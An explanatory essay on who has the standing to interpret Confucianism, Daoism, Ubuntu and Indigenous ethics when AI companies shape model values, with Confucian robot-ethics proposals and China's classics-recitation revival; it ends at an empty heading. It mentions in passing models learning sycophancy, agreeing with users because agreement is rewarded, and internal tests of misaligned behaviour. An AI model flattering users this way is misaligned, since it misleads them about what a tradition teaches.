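# Who speaks for Confucianism, Daoism and other traditions without a church when AI values are set

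## Ethical traditions without a church, and how they reach AI systems

Confucianism, Daoism, Ubuntu and the traditions of Indigenous peoples are bodies of ethical teaching and practice with no pope, synod or council that can decide for all their followers what they teach. This has long concerned scholars and believers, and it now concerns AI companies too, because they decide how their systems behave on moral questions and some want to draw on more than one culture. AI value-setting consists of their decisions about training text, written principles, human feedback and outside advice. It is part of alignment, the work of making an AI system act on intended values.

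A developer who wants a Catholic view knows whom to ask, because the Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* reserves the authentic interpretation of scripture and tradition to the bishops in communion with the pope. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican, according to *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* in The Korea Times. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the "constitution", a long statement of values that it uses to train its Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outside reviewers in the document's acknowledgements were Catholic clergy, one of them a bishop.

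A developer who wants a Confucian view has no official body to consult. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father has been cheating the tax office and asks what a Confucian would do. In a famous exchange in the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, a local ruler boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father over a stolen sheep. Confucius replies that among his people fathers and sons cover for each other, and that uprightness lies in that. Chinese philosophers spent much of the 2000s arguing over whether the passage excuses corruption. No one has the interpretive authority to settle the argument, meaning the standing to say what a tradition teaches in a way that gives others reason to defer.

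These traditions do have institutions. Daoism has ordained priests, Indonesia's Confucians have a national council, and many Indigenous peoples have governments. "Without a church" means only that no single body can make decisions that bind all adherents. Indonesia's council, for example, has no authority over a Confucian in Seoul. Judaism, Sunni Islam and Hinduism also lack such a body.

### The traditions

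Europeans coined the word "Confucianism". The Chinese word is *ru*, which covers both the scholars and their teaching. The teaching goes back to Kongzi, or Confucius (551–479 BCE). His followers compiled the *Analects*, and later thinkers such as Mencius and Xunzi built on his ideas while disagreeing about whether human nature is good. They share a concern with the cultivation of character, ritual propriety and the duties that come with a place in a family or an office. Confucians have relied on classics and commentary where Catholics rely on bishops, and for long stretches the imperial court decided which interpretations were official. From the early fourteenth century until 1905, the civil service examinations rested largely on the commentaries of Zhu Xi (1130–1200). After the court abolished the examinations and then itself fell, Confucianism no longer had a central authority. Teachers,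 private academies and family rites remained, as did the separate Confucian traditions of Korea, Japan and Vietnam.

Daoism draws on two ancient Chinese books: the *Daodejing*, which legend credits to a sage called Laozi, and the *Zhuangzi*, a collection of parables and arguments. Both commend *wu-wei*, acting without forcing, which English versions often render as "non-action" or "doing nothing". Daoist communities with priests, liturgies and moral precepts developed from the second century CE, and the Daoist canon that the Ming court printed in 1445 contains roughly 1,500 texts. Translators often render the Chinese terms *daojia* and *daojiao* as "philosophical" and "religious" Daoism. Priestly authority passes from master to disciple within a lineage. A reader in California who owns a paperback *Daodejing* and a priest in Taiwan who conducts funerals may both call themselves Daoists, though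 neither has authority over the other.

Ubuntu is a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, including Zulu and Xhosa, and neighbouring languages have close equivalents. People usually explain it with the proverb "a person becomes a person through other people." Ubuntu has no founder and no scripture. People learn it, mostly from elders, through proverbs, hospitality, mourning and the way a family or village settles a quarrel. Writers began to set it out as a philosophy only in the twentieth century. In 1995, judges of South Africa's Constitutional Court appealed to ubuntu when they struck down the death penalty. Their interpretation carries weight in South African law, but an elder in Zimbabwe has no obligation to follow it.

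The label "Indigenous traditions" covers thousands of traditions. The United Nations counts about 476 million Indigenous people in some 90 countries. Their teachings are usually tied to a particular land, language and kin group, and people pass on much of the knowledge through speech, ceremony and work, sometimes only to those with the right to hear it. Elders and knowledge keepers are usually the authorities. Many peoples also govern themselves. The Navajo Nation has an elected council and courts that apply Navajo customary law. An AI developer can therefore consult a body that speaks for the Navajo, but no body speaks for Indigenous ethics as a whole. The Navajo body may also refuse to take part, and a growing number of peoples claim data sovereignty, the right to govern data about themselves, their land and their knowledge.

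### Four routes into an AI system

Ethical traditions first reach a language model through its training text, an enormous body of writing that includes religious and philosophical works. The model learns by predicting the next word in this text, so it absorbs Confucianism as the texts present it, without anyone setting a policy on Confucianism at this stage. The chief Confucian virtue, *ren*, has been translated in different ways. James Legge, a nineteenth-century Scottish missionary, often translated it as "benevolence" or "perfect virtue", and his versions are long out of copyright and free online. In 1998 the philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont chose "authoritative conduct", because they take *ren* to be something people achieve in their relations with others. A model trained on far more text with Legge's wording than with theirs will presumably lean toward his reading, though only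 the developer could count how often each appears.

Developers also write down a list of principles, called a constitution, and train a model to follow it. *C3AI* (2025), a study of such principles, reproduces one from an earlier Anthropic list that calls for the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to people with a non-western education or background, a group that includes most of humanity. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes how a constitution shapes a model's behaviour. A model guided by the constitution criticises and rewrites an answer to a harmful request, and the developers then use the original request and the rewritten answer as training data. The researchers tried four constitutions, one consequentialist (judging acts by their results) and three based on Kant or Aristotle.

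A developer could write a Confucian constitution, but someone would have to choose its contents. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PICACO*, made such a choice for a lighter technique, in which the principles go into the instructions a model receives at the moment of use and the model itself stays unchanged. They began with the Five Constants, a standard list of Confucian virtues, and matched them to the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz:

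| Confucian virtue | Common translation | Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| *ren* | benevolence, humaneness | Benevolence |
| *yi* | rightness | Conformity |
| *li* | ritual propriety | Tradition |
| *zhi* and *xin* | wisdom and trustworthiness | Security |

The second row, which pairs *yi* with Schwartz's Conformity, is the weak one. Conformity means holding back from acts that might upset others or break social expectations. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe *yi* as more than the ability to follow rules, and the *Xunzi*, one of the founding Confucian books, advises following *yi* rather than one's father and the Way rather than one's ruler. A model that does well on their four values would show plenty of deference and perhaps little of the duty to correct a superior, which the classics also teach. Two other models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, graded the answers for conformity to the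 chosen values on a five-point scale, and some of the dilemmas in the project's data came from an advice column in *The New York Times Magazine*. The shorthand may be adequate for the project's aim, which was to test whether a model can balance several values at once, but as an account of Confucianism it is one team's reading of some reference books and translations.

Part of the trouble may be the search for ethics in the form of principles. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, said in a Korea Times story that the picture of religion as a rule book comes from scriptural religions, ultimately the Abrahamic ones. By his argument, anyone who looks for extractable principles will favour the traditions that keep their ethics in that form and distort those that do not. Ubuntu seems an obvious candidate for distortion, and Confucian ritual nearly as obvious.

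Human feedback can shape a model without any text about a tradition. Raters compare two answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the first until its answers score well. Suppose the question is whether a woman should give up a post abroad to look after her widowed mother. One answer starts from her career and suggests paid care, and the other starts from what she owes her mother. A rater in Seoul and a rater in Seattle may well choose differently, even if neither thinks of Confucius. Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, cite research on sycophancy, a known side effect of feedback in which models learn to agree with the user because agreement is rewarded. A model could then confirm a user's existing belief that Confucianism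 is a doctrine of obedience.

Of these routes, only consultation lets a person knowingly speak for a tradition. CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 a Geneva-based interfaith group brought religious leaders together with representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI in New York for a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. Outsiders can seldom tell what such talks change, but Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, which reports dialogues with more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, describes one traceable result. After scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed with the company how a mentor can serve as an outside conscience, staff gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several of the company's internal tests, but Anthropic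 gave no figures and had not yet worked out whether the reminder or merely the pause caused the drop.

From outside, the routes are hard to tell apart. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tests whether models bring up religion when people ask about grief, forgiveness or family duty, among other matters. Models do so less than people expect, and even the study's non-religious participants rated religious perspectives as moderately relevant. Some models use religious language more readily than others, but the researchers could not say whether training data, alignment or prompts account for the difference. A critic who finds a chatbot's answers about Daoism thin has the same difficulty deciding what the company should change.

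### Knowing a tradition and speaking for it

Six kinds of people and institutions claim some standing to interpret these traditions. Academics base their claim on research, and many work in comparative philosophy, which uses traditions such as the Chinese and the Western to interpret each other. Revivalists run academies and *dujing* classes, in which children memorise and recite the classics, and tend to believe that people understand the teaching by living it. States fund institutes, supervise clergy and decide which classics go into schoolbooks. Ordained lineages, chiefly Daoist, appeal to transmission from master to disciple. Popular authors rely on their readership, and a bestseller can reach more people than any monastery. Community bodies, such as tribal councils or the Confucian council in Indonesia, base their claim on being accountable to their members.

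Arguments among these claimants often confuse the question of who knows what a tradition teaches with the question of who may speak for the people who hold it. Evidence settles the first question, as far as anything does. If a philologist in Leiden misreads a line of Mencius, any colleague can show her the parallel passages, and she should accept the correction. Speaking for people requires their consent, or an office they accept, and a way for them to withdraw either. The philologist may know far more about Mencius than any official of the Indonesian council, but the official still has a better claim to tell a government or an AI company what Indonesian Confucians want.

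Catholicism separates scholarship from binding interpretation. The Catechism credits theological research with deepening the knowledge of revealed truth and leaves binding interpretation to the bishops. In a tradition without such an office, an invitation from an AI company can make a guest seem to be an official representative. Mint reported in *Anthropic vs OpenAI* that Swami Sarvapriyananda, a monk of the Ramakrishna Order who heads the Vedanta Society of New York, described being invited to Anthropic's headquarters to discuss AI ethics. He can explain his own school of Vedanta with authority, but Hindus of rival schools never asked him to speak for them, and nothing in the report suggests that he claimed to. Some developers are careful not to claim such authority. *ArGen* (2025) turns ideas from Dharmic traditions, the family that includes Hinduism and Buddhism, into machine-readable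 rules, and presents the result as "one specific interpretation" with no claim to be definitive.

A chatbot can blur the same line by the way it answers. Das and colleagues interviewed 15 Bangladeshi Hindus, aged 25 to 63, about their use of AI for religious purposes. A 52-year-old woman with little training in scripture asked it for verses that fitted her troubles at the office. She called it "kind of like a bridge" but did not treat it as a final authority. Other participants objected that the systems reduced Hinduism's many traditions to a single account and imitated divine presence. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, so it cannot show how common either reaction is. It does show that the difference between explaining a scripture and speaking with its authority matters to some believers. Das and colleagues want AI systems to disclose their limits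 and keep disagreements visible. Such a chatbot could explain how non-dualist and dualist teachers understand the self and ultimate reality, and would leave the choice between them to the user or the user's own teacher.

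## The case for academic philosophers

Confucian books are hard to read, and academics are the people who train to read them. The *Analects* is in classical Chinese, its sayings are short and mostly lack context, and scholars have written commentaries on it for about two thousand years. A dispute over a passage can depend on one character. New evidence also still appears. In 1993 archaeologists opened a tomb from about 300 BCE at Guodian, in central China, and found long-lost Confucian texts among its bamboo strips. Few people outside universities can read such strips.

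Academics also have to show their evidence. A philosopher who claims in a journal that Confucius put loyalty first must cite the passages, and referees and rivals can check them. Professors don't have to please a congregation or, if they have secure posts in free countries, a government ministry. Their independence varies, since most philosophers in China work at state universities. But even there, professors have attacked one another's readings of Confucius in print for years, as a long quarrel over the stolen sheep will show.

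### What philosophers have given AI ethics

In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), Shannon Vallor draws on Confucianism to examine how new technology affects human character. She argues that no one can foresee the effects of new technologies well enough to rely on fixed rules or predicted consequences, so people need practised judgement. To explain how people acquire it, she identifies seven elements of self-cultivation common to Aristotle, Confucianism and Buddhism, including habit, self-examination, an understanding of one's relationships and the gradual extension of moral concern to more people. In her chapter on care robots, she uses Mencius's idea that a good person does not avoid certain troubles, and argues that someone who hands a sick parent over to a machine may lose the practice that makes people caring. She concludes that a good future needs better people as well as better technology.

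The philosopher Benjamin Huff, reviewing *Technology and the Virtues* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, found Vallor's accounts of the three traditions representative but noted that she relies on secondary literature for her interpretations. He added that the traditions' moral heroes would find much to criticise in one another, and that her list of twelve virtues does not directly carry forward any tradition's own list. Vallor uses Confucianism as one contribution to a new ethic, so a developer should not mistake her account of it for a statement of what Confucians hold.

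Pak-Hang Wong's *Rituals and Machines* (2019) gives a more Confucian answer to Vallor's worry about what she calls moral deskilling. Nurses learn to comfort patients by caring for them, so robot caregivers could remove both the need for the skill and the chance to learn it. Wong considers three accounts of how people become virtuous, taken from the philosopher Nancy Snow. If virtue is a by-product of doing a job well, people have no reason to keep it up once a machine does the job better. If virtue is a skill that individuals deliberately practise, the whole burden falls on users and designers, who control less than this account assumes. On the Confucian account, people acquire virtue by taking part in *li*, the shared rituals and courtesies that prescribe how to treat a parent, a guest or a mourner. Losing the rituals of care would therefore damage a whole community's understanding of care.

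Wong concludes that designers should treat *li* as the standard for technology. A care robot may support a family's rituals of care but should not take over the family's part in them. He would also allow technology to prompt good conduct, such as a mobile phone designed to shout back at users who talk too loudly in public. He concedes that rituals change slowly and may break down when technology changes quickly. He replies that communities have revised rituals before, and that a break so radical would undermine other moral standards too, but he calls these answers "far from satisfactory". Wong declared no outside funding, which supports the claim that scholars are independent. The journal accepted the article, after one revision, eighteen days after he submitted it, so the case for scholarly scrutiny depends more on what rivals write afterwards.

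Other philosophers have written instructions for the machines themselves. JeeLoo Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, derives seven rules for robots from virtues in the *Analects*:

| What the robot must do | Virtue | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfil its assigned role before anything else | *zhong*, loyalty | 4.15, 8.14 |
| Avoid imposing what people would most dislike, if it has other options | *shu*, reciprocity | 15.24 |
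| Speak and act in a trustworthy way | *xin*, trustworthiness | 1.13 |
| Assess each situation and do what is appropriate | *yi*, righteousness | 4.10 |
| Be humble in manner and speech | *gong*, humility | 16.10 |
| Respect the task and the person it is talking to | *jing*, respectfulness | 16.10 |
| Help people improve morally, within the limits of the first two rules, and refuse to help with immoral projects | *ren*, humanity | 6.30, 12.16 |

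Liu admits that turning the *Analects* into rules takes "a liberal interpretation". Her choice of the first rule depends on reading loyalty as devotion to one's role, whereas many readers take it to mean devotion to a superior. She tests the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Under these rules, a robot that drives the trolley should divert it, because that is part of its job, but a robot that happens to be passing should do nothing. No robot should push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. A self-driving car should protect its driver and not swerve into a tree to save a school bus. These answers depend heavily on what each role involves, which in practice the manufacturer would decide.

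Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian Robot Ethics*, worked from Liu's earlier set of three rules. They argue that a robot should help the people around it become better, and that designers must first decide which relationships a robot can have. The Confucian classics list five: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Robots might have their own list, such as supervisor and subordinate, or friends. The choice affects behaviour, because a Confucian friend has a duty to remonstrate, or object openly, when a friend does wrong.

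Zhu and colleagues are unusual in having tested part of their idea. In their example, someone asks a robot instructor to help with cheating. It can reply "Wouldn't that be cheating?", which points to a rule, or "Would a good instructor do that?", which points to its role. In their preliminary results, people thought that robots using role-based replies fulfilled their roles better. But the replies did not make people noticeably more reflective about their own conduct, the effect a Confucian teacher would most want. Zhu and colleagues suspected that they had paid too little attention to culture, context and time in their experiments.

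Confucian philosophers also disagree about what a robot is. Zhu and colleagues quote Wong's view that Confucians regard personhood as something one achieves, so people could attribute it to a robot that takes on ethically relevant roles. *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, 2023) instead builds on *Just Hierarchy* (2020), in which the political theorists Daniel Bell and Pei Wang defend some unequal relationships as morally justified. On this view, AI systems are tools that rank below people, and people should judge them by whether they help users fulfil their obligations as parents, children or colleagues. Bell and Wang's case for ranking machines below people draws heavily on Marxist thought about technology, so it is only partly Confucian. Zhu also raises the difficulty that a child with autism may treat a therapeutic robot as much more than a tool.

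Chenyang Li takes a middle position in *A Fundamental Difference between Virtuous Humans and Virtuous Robotic AI Systems* (2025), arguing that a machine can be virtuous, but only in a limited way. His evidence is that the Chinese classics apply the word *de*, usually translated as "virtue", to things and animals as well as to people. In a Portuguese version of the essay, published in the newspaper *Hoje Macau* in 2026, Li cites *Analects* 14.33, where Confucius says that people praise a good horse for its *de* and not for its strength. By the same reasoning, a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans floors thoroughly and lasts for years has the virtue proper to its function, without needing consciousness. A human being also needs the virtues of particular jobs, but has the further aim of living well as a human being. This takes *ren* in its broad sense, which Confucius explained in *Analects* 17.6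 as a combination of respect, tolerance, trustworthiness, diligence and kindness. Li concludes that no machine built for a purpose has this comprehensive virtue. Critics reply that a robot can only imitate virtue, because it lacks the right reasons for acting. Li answers that this idea of virtue is narrower than the one in the Chinese classics, and narrower than some of Aristotle's own remarks.

### Role ethics and virtue ethics

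These disagreements stem from a dispute over what kind of ethics Confucianism is. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont read it as role ethics, in which morality consists in living one's family and social roles well. They hold that Confucius saw people as "relational persons constituted by the roles they live". On this view, a woman who is a daughter, a sister, a teacher and a neighbour has no separate self behind those roles. The rival reading is virtue ethics, in which morality is mainly about good character. Philip J. Ivanhoe, Stephen Angle, May Sim and Jiyuan Yu have defended or used some form of this reading, often by comparing Confucius with Aristotle.

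According to Angle's *On Confucian Role Ethics*, a post on a blog about Chinese philosophy, Ames and Rosemont's case rests on two premises. The first is that Western theories, including Aristotle's, appeal to something independent of ordinary relationships, such as a universal principle or a fixed human nature, while early Confucians did not. The second is that the vocabulary of virtue forces Confucius into Western categories. They say that Sim and Yu, for example, tend to note what he lacks when comparing him with Aristotle. Angle observes that Sim and Yu also criticise Aristotle in the light of Confucius. He describes the label "role ethics" as partly a strategic choice, which Ames and Rosemont made because philosophers so often play down the differences between Chinese and Western thought.

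Several passages support a role-ethics reading. In *Analects* 12.11 a duke asks about government, and Confucius answers that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. Much of Book 10 describes how Confucius dressed, stood and spoke on different occasions, with hardly any general principles. He also adjusts his teaching to the student. In 11.22 he tells one disciple to act at once on what he learns and tells another to consult his father and elder brothers first. When a third disciple asks why, he explains that the first hangs back and the second is too eager.

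Advocates of virtue ethics can point to *Analects* 4.5, where Confucius says that a gentleman does not depart from *ren* even for the length of a meal. That sounds like a character trait that a person keeps in every role. In *Mencius* 2A6, someone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm and compassion, even if they have no relationship with the child. *Analects* 5.19 is perhaps the most awkward passage for role ethics. The prime minister Ziwen took office three times without joy and lost it three times without resentment, and he briefed his successor each time. Confucius calls him loyal but will not call him *ren*. Ames and Rosemont can reply that living a role well takes more than conscientious office work. But they then need a standard for living a role well, and that standard begins to resemble an account of good character.

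In reply to readers of his post, Angle accepts that relationships make people who they are, but he thinks a person is more than the sum of her present roles, partly because she has to balance roles that conflict. Another reader objected that the *Analects* does contain a general formula, the saying about not imposing on others what you do not want yourself. Angle replied that scholars can still ask whether Confucius meant it as a fixed principle or as good advice, a question that counting passages is unlikely to settle.

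For an AI developer, virtue ethics suggests a system with the same character wherever it is used, while role ethics suggests one whose conduct changes with its position. The choice is less stark in practice. Liu calls her approach virtue ethics, but her first rule is about roles, and Zhu and colleagues present her earlier rules as role ethics. Wong adopts role ethics in a note and says that ritual supplies a standard on either reading.

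### The stolen sheep

In *Analects* 13.18, Confucius is told of an upright man who testified against his father for theft, and he responds by approving of fathers and sons who "cover" for each other. Scholars can clarify what this means. The character for the theft is *rang*, which old commentators explained as keeping an animal that had strayed onto one's land, a lesser offence than raiding a neighbour's pen. The character for covering is *yin*, which can mean hiding something or merely not speaking of it. Confucius says that uprightness "lies in" covering, not that covering is uprightness. He uses the same phrase in 7.16, where joy lies in a life of coarse food and water. Coarse food is not itself joy, so by analogy silence about a theft may be an occasion for uprightness without being upright in itself.

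Despite these points, a fierce dispute broke out in China. In 2002 the philosopher Liu Qingping published an article about two stories that Mencius tells of Shun, a legendary sage king. In one, Mencius says that if Shun's father had killed a man, Shun would have given up the throne and fled with him to the coast. In the other, Shun gives a territory to a brother who had tried to murder him. Liu Qingping argued that such conduct is corruption, and that Confucianism encourages it by putting family affection above every other value. He saw the same fault in Analects 13.18, because he thought a believer in universal justice should side with the owner of the sheep.

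Guo Qiyong, a philosopher at Wuhan University, replied the same year. He argued that *yin* means keeping silent, not helping with a crime, and that Confucians separated family life, where affection comes first, from public life, where duty does. He also argued that a state that makes children inform on their parents destroys a trust worth far more than a sheep, and that many legal systems excuse close relatives from giving evidence. Guo collected the exchange in a large volume in 2004. Deng Xiaomang, a Kant expert also at Wuhan, renewed the attack in 2007, and English-language journals took up the argument too. In 2012 China amended its criminal procedure law so that courts can no longer force a defendant's spouse, parents or children to appear as witnesses. The amendment matches Guo's view of good law, but it is not evidence about what Confucius meant. Philology can support Guo's reading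 of *yin*, but it cannot answer Liu Qingping's objection that keeping silent about a theft is wrong.

Suppose a household robot sees its owner take a parcel from a neighbour's doorstep. None of the philosophers discusses this case, but their arguments have fairly clear implications for it. On Ames and Rosemont's approach, fathers and sons may cover for each other because of their relationship, so the designer must first decide what relationship the robot has with its owner. If the robot is a friend, Zhu and colleagues' argument requires it to remonstrate. It might ask whether a good neighbour would keep the parcel, or it might rebuke the owner outright. Zhu and colleagues note that a question may encourage reflection, while a rebuke shows more commitment to the role.

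JeeLoo Liu's rules would lead to a more reserved robot. She leaves out filial piety, the devotion of children to parents, because she thinks a robot specially devoted to its designer or adoptive parents could endanger society. Her robot therefore has no family duty to cover for anyone. It would refuse to hide the parcel because its last rule forbids helping with immoral projects. It would probably not call the police either, since its first rule keeps it to its job. Liu supports that rule with *Analects* 8.14, which warns against meddling in the business of an office one does not hold. Her rule of trustworthiness would normally stop the robot from lying if an officer asked, though she allows that a lie is sometimes the more virtuous act.

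A virtue ethicist would ask what an upright and humane person would do in the robot's place. Such a person would care about the neighbour as well as the owner. The philosopher Huang Yong argues that the son in *Analects* 13.18 stays silent in public so that he can put his father right in private, and *Analects* 4.18 advises children to remonstrate gently with their parents. A robot with this character would urge the owner to return the parcel. If the owner refused, it might tell the neighbour, since 13.18 protects a father but not an owner.

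According to Li, a robot that cleans and cooks well has all the virtue it was made for, and its response to theft depends on the principles that people install. Li describes two versions, which he first proposed in 2021. In one, based on Mencius, who believed that people are born with the beginnings of goodness, the robot has an overriding principle of doing no harm. In the other, based on Xunzi, who believed that people learn morality from society, the robot obeys a set of rules, as a driverless car obeys traffic rules, and has no higher principle to protect humanity. This second robot would report the theft if its rules required it and would otherwise keep cleaning.

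Most of these robots would refuse to help the thief. They differ on whether to speak to the owner and whether to tell anyone else, and a developer would have to choose. Wong's approach suggests also considering whether the owner's daughter should be the one to speak, since a robot that always spoke first could deprive her of the chance.

### Whom professors answer to

Critics often object that academics are not accountable to a tradition's adherents. A Confucian in Jakarta who thinks JeeLoo Liu was wrong to drop filial piety cannot vote her out, and no assembly of Confucians approved her seven rules. Scholars reply that they claim to know the tradition, not to represent its adherents, so their reading of *yin* needs good evidence rather than adherents' approval.

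The reply succeeds for claims about words, texts and the history of their interpretation, but these philosophers also make proposals about what to do with a tradition. Liu chose seven virtues and left out filial piety, which she calls core to Confucian ethics. *Analects* 1.2 describes it, together with respect for elders, as the root of *ren*. Her reason for the omission is robot safety, which may be a good reason, but no reading of the *Analects* could establish it. Ames and Rosemont chose a label partly to correct an imbalance between Chinese and Western philosophy. A Confucian who dislikes these proposals has grounds for objecting that expertise in classical Chinese does not justify them.

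Some scholars also make claims about living people. Zhu and colleagues write that understanding Confucian ethics is critical for understanding how policymakers, businesspeople and the public in China, Japan, Korea and Singapore view robots. That may be true, but researchers would need surveys and interviews to show it. A Korean engineer may never have opened the *Analects*, and an expert on the text has no special knowledge of her opinions.

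Philosophers hold one another to account, which gives outsiders some protection against one-sided readings. Someone who had read only Liu Qingping would learn from Guo's reply that *yin* need not mean concealing a crime. Guo's readers, in turn, would learn from Liu Qingping that someone still has to defend the interests of the sheep's owner. This protects only a developer who reads both, and nothing obliges a company to consult more than one professor.

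## The case for Confucian academies and classics-reading groups

People who revive Confucianism outside the universities hold that it is a way of life, learned by reciting the classics, practising the rituals and working on one's character under a teacher. On this view, someone who has done these things for years knows Confucianism better than a professor who has published on it. This is a more basic objection to professors speaking for the tradition than the fact that nobody elected them.

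The classics support this view well. Xunzi wrote that learning begins with reciting the classics and ends with reading the rites. The gentleman's learning, he said, enters through the ear, lodges in the heart and spreads to his limbs, while the petty man's enters through the ear and leaves by the mouth. In *Analects* 17.21 a disciple proposes cutting the mourning period for parents from three years to one. Confucius asks whether the disciple would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing brocade so soon. He later gives a reason, that a child spends its first three years in its parents' arms, but he first appeals to what a mourner feels, and a philologist can explain every character in the passage without ever having felt it.

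Some New Confucians, thinkers who restate Confucianism for modern life, also see themselves as interpreters of the tradition for their own time rather than as researchers of old texts. Xiao (2017) found this view among the five examined in *当代大陆新儒家批判* ("A Critique of Contemporary New Confucians in Mainland China").

### Recitation before explanation

The largest revival movement began in Taiwan in 1994, when Wang Caigui, an educator who had studied under the philosopher Mou Zongsan, opened classes in which children recited the classics. He blamed early twentieth-century reformers for pushing classical Chinese out of the schools. He told Taiwan Today that he did not object to learning science and democracy from the West, only to the reformers' denial that Chinese civilisation had any value. In 2001 he lectured at Beijing Normal University, and video discs of the lecture inspired people across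 mainland China to open *dujing* (classics-reading) classes and schools.

Wang Caigui thinks children should memorise the best books while memorising comes easily, and understand them as adults. According to the news magazine Sixth Tone, he would forbid teachers to explain the texts before a child is 13. *Development, Controversies, and Reflections*, by the sociologist Canglong Wang (2025), describes the strictest version, in which pupils recite for ten hours a day over ten years and put off mathematics and science. Wang Caigui's target is 300,000 words by heart, a third of them English. Students then spend another ten years at an academy interpreting what they have memorised, and finish with the complete works of Mou Zongsan. This last stage is hard to reconcile with the claim that practice outranks scholarship, because Mou was a professor. Wang Caigui could reply that his students reach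 Mou only after two decades of preparation, while a university student may start with him.

Daily life in these schools is deliberately monotonous. The South China Morning Post's *Classically framed* described a boarding school below Wutong Mountain, in Shenzhen, where pupils recited for six hours a day, went through a single book up to 600 times and took no exams.

Nobody has a reliable count of the schools. A 2014 newspaper estimate was that about 3,000 old-style private schools had opened over the previous decade, with thousands of pupils of compulsory school age, but China publishes no official figures to check it against.

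### Academies, charity classes and a congregation

Jiang Qing, probably the best-known Confucian revivalist in mainland China, founded an academy in the mountains of Guizhou province in 1996 with his disciple Zhou Beichen. Daniel Bell, the political theorist who co-wrote *Just Hierarchy*, visited and found the residents reading classics in the morning, discussing them in the afternoon and singing together in the evening. Zhou lived there until 2003. Seven years of study with one master is a far stronger basis for the revivalists' claim to speak for Confucianism than a childhood spent reciting the classics.

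Jiang has also proposed a three-house parliament for China, in a plan that he and Bell summarised in 2012. Voters and occupational groups would choose the members of the first house. A direct descendant of Confucius would lead the second, which would represent the nation's history and religions. The third, the House of Exemplary Persons, would consist of scholars who had passed examinations on the Confucian classics, and it would hold a final veto. These scholars could strike down a law for violating Confucian morality, which would give Confucianism an interpretive authority it now lacks.

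Other groups are more modest. In 2000, students from Peking University, Tsinghua University and elsewhere founded Yidan Academy and taught the classics to schoolchildren in their spare time. In Anhui province, the Buddhist monk Jingkong opened a centre that used the *Dizigui*, a short rulebook for children, to teach people moral conduct.

Zhou Beichen went on to found a congregation. His Hall of the Sage Confucius opened in a Shenzhen park in 2009, with an altar, an incense burner and a room for classical music, and offers rituals, readings and courses. *Carrying the Confucian Torch to the Masses* (Billioud, 2010) reports that the hall had four employees, paid by a sympathetic business group. Zhou told Billioud that about 3,000 people took part regularly, a figure Billioud treats with caution. Zhou hoped to open 20 or 30 more halls, supported partly by fees for weddings, funerals and company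 training, and he hoped Confucianism would eventually become a national religion. *The Birth of a Religious Group* (Chen, 2016) reports that an unrelated "Confucian Congregation" in Fujian province started with one person who performed supernatural healings.

### What the fieldwork found

The fullest account of these groups is *The Sage and the People*, by the French scholars Sébastien Billioud and Joël Thoraval. They began the project in 2004 and spent the next eight years on fieldwork in various parts of China. They also worked in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and studied education, religion and politics together.

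The people Billioud and Thoraval met came from every social class. Their paper *The Contemporary Revival of Confucianism* (2008) tells one convert's story at length. An article by Billioud alone mentions a restaurant owner in Shenzhen who preached Confucianism to people on her premises and hoped for salvation from a polluted society. One businessman had involved around 1,000 employees of his education companies in reading the classics and other Confucian activities. Each year a group of activists who called themselves "believers" met in Qufu, Confucius's home town, to celebrate his birth away from the official festival.

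Billioud sorts the promoters' motives into conviction, money and politics, and stresses that one person often has more than one. A company that sold the classics at a profit also held regular reading sessions for its staff. On a car journey through Hebei province, Billioud listened for hours as activists with university jobs discussed how to profit from Confucius's popularity.

Parents usually had other reasons for choosing classics education. *Reinventing Confucian Education in Contemporary China* (Wang and Billioud, 2022) introduces studies of families who disliked the exam-driven state schools and saw selfishness and money worship around them. Many later had to send their children back, because only the state system leads to the college entrance exam. The anthropologist Zeng Yukun, whose work is summarised there, studied two schools where pupils read aloud for eight hours a day. This could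 strain their voices and eyesight, so some teachers had them listen to recordings on special machines instead. Zeng argues that the participants see the repetition as a way to sharpen the mind, nurture character and ultimately pursue the Way.

In *Jiaohua* (2007), Billioud and Thoraval found a "paradoxical anti-intellectualism" in the movement. In his review of their book, Ji (2015) explains that the activists trust ordinary people's capacity to absorb traditional knowledge more than they trust the theories of an elite. That attitude opens the revival to a restaurant owner who has never studied philosophy. It also leaves the activists with few ways to settle their many disagreements about what the tradition requires. Wang and Billioud describe the movement's Confucianism as a reservoir from which activists pick what inspires them. They note that the activists' methods sometimes contradict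 one another and often depart from those of earlier Confucian teachers.

Earlier teachers did link reading with character. *Pedagogical Philosophy of a Village Schoolteacher* (2024) examines the writings of a teacher named Liu, who followed both Zhu Xi and the later philosopher Wang Yangming and treated reading the classics as part of self-cultivation. But Zhu Xi told readers to recite a text until its words seemed to come from their own mouths, and then to reflect until its ideas seemed to come from their own minds, while Wang Caigui's pupils may wait ten years before they begin to reflect.

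### Quarrels over reciting

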